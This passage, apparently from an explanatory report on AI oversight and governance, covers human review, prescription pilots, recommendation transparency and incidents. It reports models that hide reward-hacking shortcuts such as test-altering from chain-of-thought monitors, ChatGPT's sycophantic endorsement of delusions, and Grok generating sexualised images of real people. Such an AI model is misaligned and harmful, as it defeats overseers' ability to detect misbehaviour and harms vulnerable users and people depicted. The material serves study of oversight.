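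The overseers therefore ignored most of the advice, but its bias still influenced their choices. A weak influence can shift the overall pattern if it always pushes in the same direction. Real recruiters might take more care, since the overseers had little at stake and would not have to work with the person they chose, but few real recruiters see a notice that their software discriminates. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

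Follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants suggest why freedom to disagree may not help. The participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when they thought the guidelines were unfair. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, argue that overseers need willingness and moral judgement as well as technical skill, and propose structured group discussions to develop them. They piloted the discussions with a company, a group of researchers and a university class to explore whether the method was practical, but did not measure whether participants caught more errors afterwards.

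Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works before relying on it. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would be slow, and experiments on overseers cost money. But it would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, who have far more control over it than the employee who checks its output.

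### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah is testing a way to reduce human oversight as evidence builds up. In October 2026 it allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, one of three new medical AI pilots described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review:

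1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

For the first hundred patients, a physician can prevent a wrong prescription. After that, they can only discover it, warn the patient and have the company fix the fault. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using, but would be much harder to defend for a drug that can do lasting damage within days.

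A hundred patients also provide limited evidence. If the AI made a serious error in 3% of cases, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. With 500 patients and no serious errors, the same reasoning rules out rates above about 0.6%. The weekly samples then have to detect any later deterioration. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, they would have only an 18% chance of seeing an error in any given week.

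The result required before oversight loosens matters more than the number of patients. In another pilot, Utah set thresholds for Legion, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, physicians review the first 250 cases before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and must agree in more than 99% before the pilot moves to monthly samples.

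The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight, so the second, larger test is valuable. But agreement is an imperfect measure of safety, because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept it too readily, as the London police did with facial recognition. The evidence would be better if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's answer.

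The state keeps some control. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's legal exemption to 12 months and to the service described in the company's proposal and safety protocol. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under any law the agreement does not waive, so they can put pressure on the company without waiting for a physician to find the fault.

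### Settings for users and rights for workers

Platforms can give some control directly to the people their systems affect. Since March 2022, China has required online platforms to let users switch off algorithmic recommendations easily, or to offer an option that does not target their personal characteristics. When a user switches recommendations off, the platform must stop providing them immediately. This switch can only turn recommendations off entirely, so someone who likes personalised videos but wants no more about dieting needs a finer control.

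Studies of YouTube disagree about how well finer controls work. A 2022 Mozilla study of more than 20,000 volunteers who had installed a browser extension found that the "Not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while the most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43%. Liu, Wu and Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the recommendations on that topic from the home page but had little effect on the suggestions beside each video.

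The difference may arise partly because the automated accounts clicked the same button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they normally would. The buttons may therefore do little unless people click them repeatedly. Liu and his co-authors surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed.

Users also struggle to tell whether a setting has worked. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) points out that each person's feed is unique and private, so nobody can easily compare it with anyone else's. A user who sees fewer dieting videos after changing a setting cannot know whether the platform responded or had fewer to show. Society has the same difficulty, because it lacks the systematic view of personalised media that audience surveys once gave of newspapers and television.

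Workers usually have more at stake than users and less freedom to leave. A food delivery app can cut off a courier's income by suspending their account. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which can include changing the system or ending its use.

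The review lets an individual courier contest a decision, while the evaluation gives couriers as a group some influence over the system. Both are slow for someone who depends on this week's earnings. The directive also requires platforms to give overseers the training and authority to override the system, and protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. But the interviews that Gaudeul and colleagues report suggest that overseers may side with their employer even when nobody threatens them.

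### When the wrong people have control

A system can be dangerous because it is highly controllable. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in China carried a health code on their phones that turned green, yellow or red according to their calculated risk of infection. Local authorities required the code for travelling and returning to work. In June 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province went to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and found that their codes had turned red.

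Liang and Liu (梁 and 刘, 2024) reconstruct the case in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* ("The Characteristics and Evolution of Perceived Algorithmic Risk in Automated Administrative Discretion"). An official inquiry counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 had come to Zhengzhou and scanned a venue code there. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that somebody sent them. The people in charge of the system had given red codes to depositors who did not meet the health criteria for one.

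The system was highly controllable by the definition at the start of this section. Identified officials could redirect it with immediate effect, and they knew whom they wanted to stop. The question that mattered was Perrier's, about which controls are acceptable, because an override that lets a doctor correct a mistaken red code also lets an official impose one.

Many depositors at first assumed that they had crossed paths with an infected person, which was what a red code was supposed to mean. But they had advantages that the retailer's rejected applicants lack. They shared an obvious characteristic and a common cause, and they could see a red code immediately. Their reports spread on social media on 13 June. Four days later Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities opened an inquiry, and on 22 June the city published its findings and the action it had taken against those responsible.

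On 8 July depositors in other provinces reported that their codes had turned red again. The city's data bureau said the same day that a system upgrade had caused a technical fault and that it had restored the codes by eight in the evening. Three days later the provincial financial regulator announced that it would begin advancing depositors' money.

Liang and Liu analysed 9,328 posts and comments about the case on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Public sentiment fell steeply in June but much less in July. They attribute the smaller fall to the faster official response. The promise of repayment may also have helped, and people may have been less shocked the second time. Public anger came before the inquiry, and the timing makes it likely that the anger caused the inquiry, but the data cannot prove this.

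They describe the episode as a principal-agent problem, in which somebody entrusted with a task uses it for their own ends because the person who delegated it cannot see what they do. Engineers could make such abuse harder by blocking any red code without a matching test result or contact record, requiring two agencies to approve manual changes, and sending a log of every change to an outside body. But officials who run the system can also order engineers to remove the block, so the log would help only if its recipient was willing to challenge them. In Zhengzhou, the pressure on officials came from public outcry and worked through the city's own disciplinary authorities, and the depositors never gained any power over the codes.

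## Transparency: who can see what, and what they can do with it

The depositors in Zhengzhou could see that their health codes had turned red, but not who had ordered the change. The officials who ran the system knew both. Transparency therefore depends on what information is available and to whom.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) lists seven objects of transparency: data, algorithms, goals, outcomes, compliance with rules, outside influence (such as payment for a higher search ranking) and the use of personal data. These may be disclosed to everyone, or only to regulators, forensic analysts or accredited researchers. Five objects cover most disputes about a system like the hiring screen.

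| Object | On the hiring screen | Usual form of disclosure | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that reads CVs and calculates scores | Published source code | Programmers and auditors |
| Data | The past applications used in training | Documents describing sources and gaps | Auditors and researchers |
| Reasons | Why one applicant scored 71 | An explanation sent to her | The applicant and her lawyer |
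| Behaviour | The scores that test CVs receive | Logs and outside tests | Auditors and regulators |
| Outcomes | Who got through, by sex and age | Statistics, such as published bias audits | Campaign groups and courts |

A system is explainable if somebody can give an accurate account of its outputs that a person can follow. Explainability is a property of the system itself, so a vendor can keep the workings of an explainable model secret or publish a model that nobody can explain. A system is auditable if it keeps adequate records and allows tests, so that an independent examiner could check it. The European Parliamentary Research Service describes transparency mainly as a tool for achieving accountability.

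### Explaining one decision

Published code shows how engineers built a system, and logs show what it did, but an applicant can learn little from either about why she was rejected. Engineers have therefore developed methods for explaining single decisions. Suppose the hiring screen adds 4 points for each year of recent experience, and an applicant needs 75 points to reach the recruiters. One woman scores 71 because the screen credits her with two years, compared with five for the average applicant.

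An attribution method divides the score among the inputs. In a model that simply adds up points, input *i* contributes

wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the number of points per unit, xᵢ is the applicant's value and x̄ᵢ is the average value. Her experience contributes 4 × (2 − 5) = −12 points compared with the average applicant. A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change that would have altered the decision, which here is a third year of experience. If she really has six years, either explanation would alert her to the misread date.

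Neither would show her whether the screen rejects women more often than men. Attribution methods also have to approximate in complex models, and two methods can explain the same decision differently, so an operator could choose the explanation that suits it.

### From disclosure to accountability

People who call for transparency usually hope that it will make operators accountable. That takes four steps:

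1. The operator discloses accurate information about what matters.
2. The audience understands the information.
3. The audience can act on it.
4. The operator has to respond.

*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency, several of which correspond to a failed step. An operator can hide important facts among many disclosures. People can see inside a system without understanding it. Disclosure also achieves little if the people who learn the truth have no power over the operator, and it may only make them cynical. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining how a system's software, staff and institutions work together, rather than the software alone. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often the steps fail.

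### What an explanation must contain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as inadequate. The customer asked how the assessment worked. The Austrian court that heard the dispute noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet supplied suggested good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

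EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

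The ruling requires disclosures that the affected person can understand, so one that only a statistician could follow does not satisfy the law. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The right covers only fully automated decisions, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each one. The Court had already limited one version of this tactic in December 2023, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bigger limitation is that each explanation concerns only one person.

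### What outsiders learned from X's code

Twitter, now called X, took the opposite approach in March 2023 and published much of the code that ranks posts in its main feed. Anyone could read it. For each post, the system predicted how likely a user was to take various actions, and calculated

score = Σ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action *k* and wₖ is the weight the company gave that action. The company also published a set of weights. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. A predicted reply was therefore worth 27 times as much as a predicted like, which helps to explain why posts that provoke arguments could do well. Readers also found labels that identified posts by the platform's owner, Elon Musk, and by Democrats and Republicans. The company said that it used the labels only for measurement, and removed them.

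Outsiders learned something about X's priorities, but they could not reproduce anyone's feed because the release left out the users' data and the trained model that made the predictions. X could also change the weights at any time, and outsiders could not confirm that the published code was the code in use. The cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed would address that last problem, but X did not offer any.

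In January 2026 X published code for a successor to its earlier recommendation system, based on the same kind of model as Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company. It learns what to recommend from users' past behaviour and has almost no hand-written ranking rules. X withheld the model's weights. Readers of the code could learn how the parts fitted together, but much less about what the system favoured, because that now depended mostly on what the model had learned.

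Researchers had already learned more about the effects of Twitter's ranking by comparing feeds. In early 2023, Milli and colleagues recorded the posts the system selected for several hundred users, along with those a chronological feed would have shown them. The system selected more posts that expressed anger or hostility towards political opponents. The published weights suggest a possible cause, but researchers could not have established the effect from the weights alone.

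### Measuring recommendations without the code

People can at least learn from a public register that a system exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of their own algorithms in 2020. China goes further by requiring many companies that use recommendation algorithms to file information with the state. By the end of 2023, its internet regulator had published 303 entries, each with brief details of an algorithm's name, principle, operation, use and purpose.

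In *如何实现"黑箱"下的算法治理？* ("How Can We Govern Algorithms inside the 'Black Box'?"), Zhang Nan, Yan Tao and Zhang Teng (2024) doubt that the register can reveal what the algorithms do. Officials may be unable to tell from the code whether the recommendations are lawful, companies keep changing the code, and regulators do not have millions of users to test it on. The researchers therefore tested whether outsiders could measure the recommendations directly.

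They chose four popular Chinese apps, two for news and two for short videos, and opened seven new accounts on each. On each app, five accounts liked, saved or commented on posts about a single subject: strange stories, celebrities, food, military affairs or history. The other two were control accounts that scrolled without reacting. Every account logged in ten times between 21 and 26 February 2022 and viewed 30 items each time, for a total of 8,400 items across all accounts.

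On one news app, the military account's favoured subject rose from 3 of 30 items at the first login to 29 at the ninth. The mix of subjects on the control accounts stayed broadly stable. In the last three logins, favoured subjects made up more than 90% of the items on two apps and about 60% on a third. The fourth app seemed to select items based on the phone rather than the account, since accounts with different interests received much the same items on the same phone.

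In the tests, the first news app also showed the celebrity account 96 strange stories out of 300 items, although none of the accounts had expressed a preference for them. A register entry would probably not include this.

Zhang Nan and colleagues had only one account per interest and six days of data, so they could not estimate the size of such effects precisely. But a rise from 3 items to 29 is too large to dismiss as chance. Their conclusion that the apps trap people with narrow interests in an "information cocoon" is less well supported, because the test accounts ignored everything outside one subject, which few real people do.

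One proposal is for regulators to set up test accounts using large numbers of virtual phone numbers and continuously check whether switching off personalised recommendations really works. Regulators could then find problems without waiting for a complaint or relying on what the company says about itself. A company might still detect the test accounts and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions during them.

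A less attractive part of the proposal is that Zhang Nan and colleagues want officials to use the results to intervene in what apps recommend on sensitive public topics. Only the state would see the full results, and the public would have no better view of the interventions than of the algorithms. Publishing the test methods and results would let outsiders check both the algorithms and the interventions.

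### Researchers' access and the fine on X

Independent researchers are another possible audience, but they cannot learn what real people see from simulated accounts. Bodo and colleagues built a browser plug-in called Robin to record what consenting volunteers encountered on an approved list of websites. They compared personalised media with banking, another opaque industry, and noted in 2017 that the public had gained disclosure duties, stress tests and independent audits for banks but not for personalised media.

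The EU's Digital Services Act has since partly filled that gap. Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access to data from very large platforms and search engines. Eligible researchers can collect public data, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, researchers who pass a stricter check can also request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

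If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request that the platform must answer. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. This procedure addresses the third and fourth steps better than publication does, because the researchers have the skills to use the data and the platform has a legal duty to respond. It does not help with the retailer's hiring screen, which is not a very large platform.

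The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for three transparency failures. X sold blue check marks that misled users about whether it had verified an account. Its public archive of advertisements was slow to use and omitted important information, such as who had paid. Its terms also barred eligible researchers from collecting public data by automated means, and its application process made access harder still. Although X had published its ranking code, these restrictions prevented outsiders from studying what the code did.

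X shut down the Commission's advertising account. Later that month the United States imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Act, and on four people from groups that campaign against disinformation and online hate. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to its new recommendation system, and in February X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court. The case shows that a legal duty can lead to a penalty for secrecy, but also that a determined operator can prolong the dispute. X was still contesting the case more than two years after the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023.

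### Is accountability after the fact better?

Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟, 2019), in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of the Principle of Algorithmic Transparency"), argues that lawyers have put too much faith in advance disclosure. He defines transparency narrowly, as a duty to reveal things like source code, inputs and outputs before any harm occurs. He thinks such disclosure is often impossible, usually unnecessary, and worse than holding operators responsible for the results.

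Transparency may be impossible because disclosure conflicts with other interests. If an airport disclosed how it picks passengers for extra searches, terrorists could study the rule. Google once published how its PageRank method ordered search results, and low-quality websites used the information to climb the rankings. Companies also invoke trade secrecy, as the developer of the COMPAS risk score did in the American case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had considered the score. Shen Weiwei accepts that some systems can be open. For instance, voters cannot change an election result merely by knowing how a voting machine counts.

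Even full disclosure may not lead to understanding. Judges and ordinary citizens cannot read code, and experts struggle to predict how many pieces of software will interact. A system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone examines it. The engineers who built AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players, were far weaker players and could not explain each of its moves. Disclosure also does not guarantee that anyone will find a fault. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used security software, went undetected for two years even though the code was public.

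Shen Weiwei prefers to assign responsibility after harm occurs, and his main example is file sharing. Early American cases about pirated music and films examined whether a network used a central server. By 2005 the courts asked instead whether a company had contributed to its users' infringement, which they could decide without settling how the software worked. Shen also argues that facts are easier to establish after an event, and that the threat of liability pushes companies to improve their technology.

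The usual reply is that accountability depends on transparency. The European Parliamentary Research Service argues that nobody can hold an organisation accountable without knowing what it is doing. The file-sharing example supports this reply more than it first appears to. Copyright owners could find their own songs on the networks, so they knew that they had been harmed and whom to sue. The retailer's applicants don't know whether they have been harmed or whom to sue. Liability works best when people notice the harm, so they need transparency most when they wouldn't otherwise notice it.

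Evidence must also be kept until someone investigates. An investigator who arrives a year after the hiring round needs the logs, the old version of the model and the data it received. Shen Weiwei reads most of the Association for Computing Machinery's seven 2017 principles as favouring regulation after the fact. One principle is that operators should record their models, data and decisions so that others can audit them. Operators have to start recording before anything goes wrong.

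Shen Weiwei's case against publishing all code to everyone remains strong. The European Parliamentary Research Service agrees that releasing source code would often not make a system meaningfully transparent, and it would tolerate opaque systems with clear benefits and demonstrably small risks. The two positions are compatible if operators have to keep records from the start, publish their goals and outcomes, and open the rest to a court or auditor when somebody has grounds to complain. Shen gives transparency a supporting role, like Dr Watson's in the Sherlock Holmes stories.

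### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Some AI models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems to offer a readable account of how a trained model reaches each result, which published code cannot provide. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warn that this method misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily damage it.

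Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how such damage can happen. Developers train models by rewarding success at tasks, and a model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program that fails it. In one small training run, not part of any product, a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

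Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Openly discussed shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the first result is. If there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 would go unmentioned. If shortcuts then rose by 26%, there would be 1,260 at the end, and about 459 would go unmentioned. Hidden shortcuts would have quadrupled, but a developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have reported a large improvement. The calculation is illustrative, because the 26% refers to features associated with shortcuts, not a count of them.

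Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the fall, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

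The run is a hard case for transparency because the readers never lost access. They could see and understand every word, and Google had full power to change the model. Only the first step, disclosure, failed, because it was penalized along with the conduct. New York's employers have a similar incentive to withhold unflattering audits.

Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such an accident. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints in test questions and looked at cases where the models used them. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Those models are now old, but newer ones may be harder to monitor.

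OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better text prediction and some changes to a model's architecture increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

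Developers can also miss these signs because nobody has a test for them yet. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its written reasoning better than any model current in October 2026, but the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

A more basic problem is that a model may do less of its reasoning in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which works outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. Such a model can pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next word. That computation leaves no text to read, so monitors would have to rely more on the model's actions and on measurements of its internal activity.

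## Safety: preventing harm before release and finding it afterwards

Developers who cannot read a model's reasoning have to judge it by what it does and what harm follows. Safety means keeping that harm below an agreed level. It differs from reliability, which means doing the intended job consistently, and from security, which means resisting people who try to break into the system or misuse it. A CV-screening tool that crashed every afternoon and left the remaining CVs to recruiters would be unreliable but fairly safe. If a thief copied applicants' home addresses from it, the tool would be insecure, even if it had scored everyone correctly.

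Reliable parts can also form an unsafe system. Suppose the retailer's application form saves dates with the month first and the screening program reads them with the day first. Each program works as its makers intended, but together they get applicants' work histories wrong. Safety engineers such as Nancy Leveson therefore treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and procedures around the software.

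### Who settles what "safe" means?

A safety target assumes agreement on what counts as harm and how much of it is too much. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone cannot supply that agreement. They illustrate the vagueness of "safe" with an ancient puzzle about the word "heap", in which removing a single grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap.

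Dobbe and colleagues discuss three common responses to this vagueness. Some researchers assume that an exact boundary exists and try to learn it by observing people's choices, but those choices may be too few to learn from, or impossible to observe without surveillance. Some critics argue that no description can capture what everybody values, and they reject certain systems outright, as opponents of facial recognition do. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can lead to anything better. Standards bodies treat the boundary as a convention and write it down, but whoever applies the standard must then deal with the remaining disagreements.

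Some of those disagreements are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which two options differ in kind and matter about equally, but neither is better. The retailer might have to choose between a screen that makes more mistakes and one that makes fewer by collecting more personal data. An engineer can measure the mistakes and the data but has no standard way to weigh one against the other. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give affected people ways to object throughout a system's life, and to keep the option of not building it. They present this as a conceptual framework and do not test whether it prevents harm.

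Many harms are undisputed, and engineers should not wait for a public debate before preventing, for example, a car from driving into a road crew. This is compatible with Dobbe and colleagues' argument, because they claim only that formal methods are not enough, not that "safe" has no technical meaning. Once people have agreed on a limit, such as one serious injury per hundred million miles, engineers can test whether a car meets it. But even people who agree that something is harmful may disagree about how to measure it, how much to accept and who has to prevent it.

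### Checks by developers and reports by outsiders

Developers can test a system before release, build in safeguards such as a filter that refuses certain requests, release it in stages, and monitor it afterwards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to ChatGPT. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Separate safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff also talked to the model and judged its behaviour, which they called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave updates to a small number of users and looked at how they rated and used them.

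Outsiders follow no such fixed order. Users complain, and volunteers or officials may collect the complaints in incident databases. Some companies pay rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who report flaws. Independent researchers search for flaws and may publish them, and employees sometimes reveal what their company knew.

| Method | Speed | What it can catch | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
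| Testing before release | Acts before anyone is harmed | Faults the testers thought to look for | A missed fault reaches every user, and a false alarm delays a useful product |
| Safeguard | Acts on each use | Requests or actions it recognises | It refuses harmless uses or lets harmful ones through |
| Staged release | Days or weeks | Faults common enough to appear among a few users | The first users bear the harm |
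| Monitoring | Minutes to months | Changes in whatever the operator measures | Harm continues while the figures look normal |
| User reports and incident databases | Hours for a striking fault, perhaps never for a subtle one | Faults nobody foresaw | The harm has already happened, and false reports waste investigators' time |
| Rewards and researchers' disclosure | Often weeks or months | Flaws that take skill to find | Details published before a fix can help attackers |
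| Whistleblowing | Usually after the harm | Warnings that the company kept to itself | The employee may lose their job |

Prevention matters most when the harm is irreversible, such as a death, because a complaint cannot undo it. Outside reports are most useful for finding problems that developers did not know to test for.

### GPT-4o: pleased users and uneasy testers

OpenAI had some warning before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. In March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, began receiving puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He asked colleagues to look into the emails, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company's investigators were looking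 for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

In April, the new version of ChatGPT did well in most automated tests. Users in the small trial preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for its tone disliked it because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people too much. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but says hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, the people who approved the release knew that experienced testers were uneasy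 and gave more weight to the trial.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that others found it endorsing delusions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the flattery. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

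The trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied on much the same evidence that had helped cause it. Engineers had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company then judged the trial partly by users' ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for the model already discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

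In this case, OpenAI had already decided that flattery was wrong but had no way to measure it, which is a more ordinary failure than the one Dobbe and colleagues describe. The company also had to decide whether a few experts' discomfort should outweigh users' approval, and no test could have settled that. It has since committed to blocking releases over problems of behaviour or personality, even when trial results look good.

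Users complained quickly, but only the most blatantly flattering version of ChatGPT was caught this way. The late March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases do not establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis.

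Such harm is hard to find in a small trial. After releasing a less flattering model in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such users, and averaging everyone's ratings would hide their experience. Much of what outsiders know about the decision comes from employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

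### Grok: a familiar harm and a missing safeguard

In the last days of 2025, people on X were using the chatbot Grok to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Britain had already made it illegal to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, and to possess a sexual image of a child, even an artificial one.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that Grok's image generator appears to have lacked the safeguards against such images that OpenAI and Google had built into theirs. A new "spicy mode" reportedly caused much of the surge. Researchers cited by Bloomberg claimed that users were generating up to 6,700 undressed images an hour. At that rate, each day of delay would have added about 160,000. Computer Weekly reports that AI Forensics studied images from the week to 1 January 2026 and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire". Of those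 images, 81% showed people presenting as women.

A safeguard would also have blocked some legitimate requests, such as a swimwear company's attempt to edit its own advertisement. But the company could have used other software, whereas a person whose image has spread online cannot reliably have it removed. When wrongly allowing a request does so much more harm than wrongly blocking one, a developer has good reason to block too much at first and relax the filter later.

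The European Commission had already asked X about Grok before the images spread. Its request for information, sent on 19 September 2025, included questions about antisemitic content the chatbot had generated earlier that year, IT-Online reports. The request did not prevent the new problem, since asking about one fault does not necessarily reveal others.

X's first public response put the responsibility on users. At the start of January, its safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Users did request the images, but punishing them afterwards would not stop Grok from producing more. Parkin's *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom* (2026) quotes a statement generated by Grok itself that it had "identified lapses in safeguards". This is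 poor evidence of what X's managers knew, because a chatbot can produce such a sentence even if nobody at the company has investigated.

Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). By 15 January, X had announced measures to stop Grok putting real people in revealing clothing. The announcement came within ten days of the regulator's first contact, although growing public outcry probably also contributed.

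The changes were also incomplete. Taylor Wessing reports that they applied to Grok's public posts but not to the Grok assistant within X, and that they depended partly on the user's location. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator opened its own on 3 February.

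Britain's Online Safety Act also left a gap. It covers pornography and material that users share with each other or find through a search. Ofcom could investigate how X handled the images on its network, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service. Whether an image fell within Ofcom's powers could therefore depend on where it was made. From 6 February it was also a crime to create or request such an image, which closed part of the gap for individuals but gave Ofcom no new power over chatbots.

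By 14 October, nine months after it opened the investigation, Ofcom had moved to deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X had met agreed targets for reviewing complaints faster and had placed new restrictions on Grok. It also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but the incomplete fix in January mattered more to the people in the pictures than any later fine.

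### Waymo: a good average and a recurring fault

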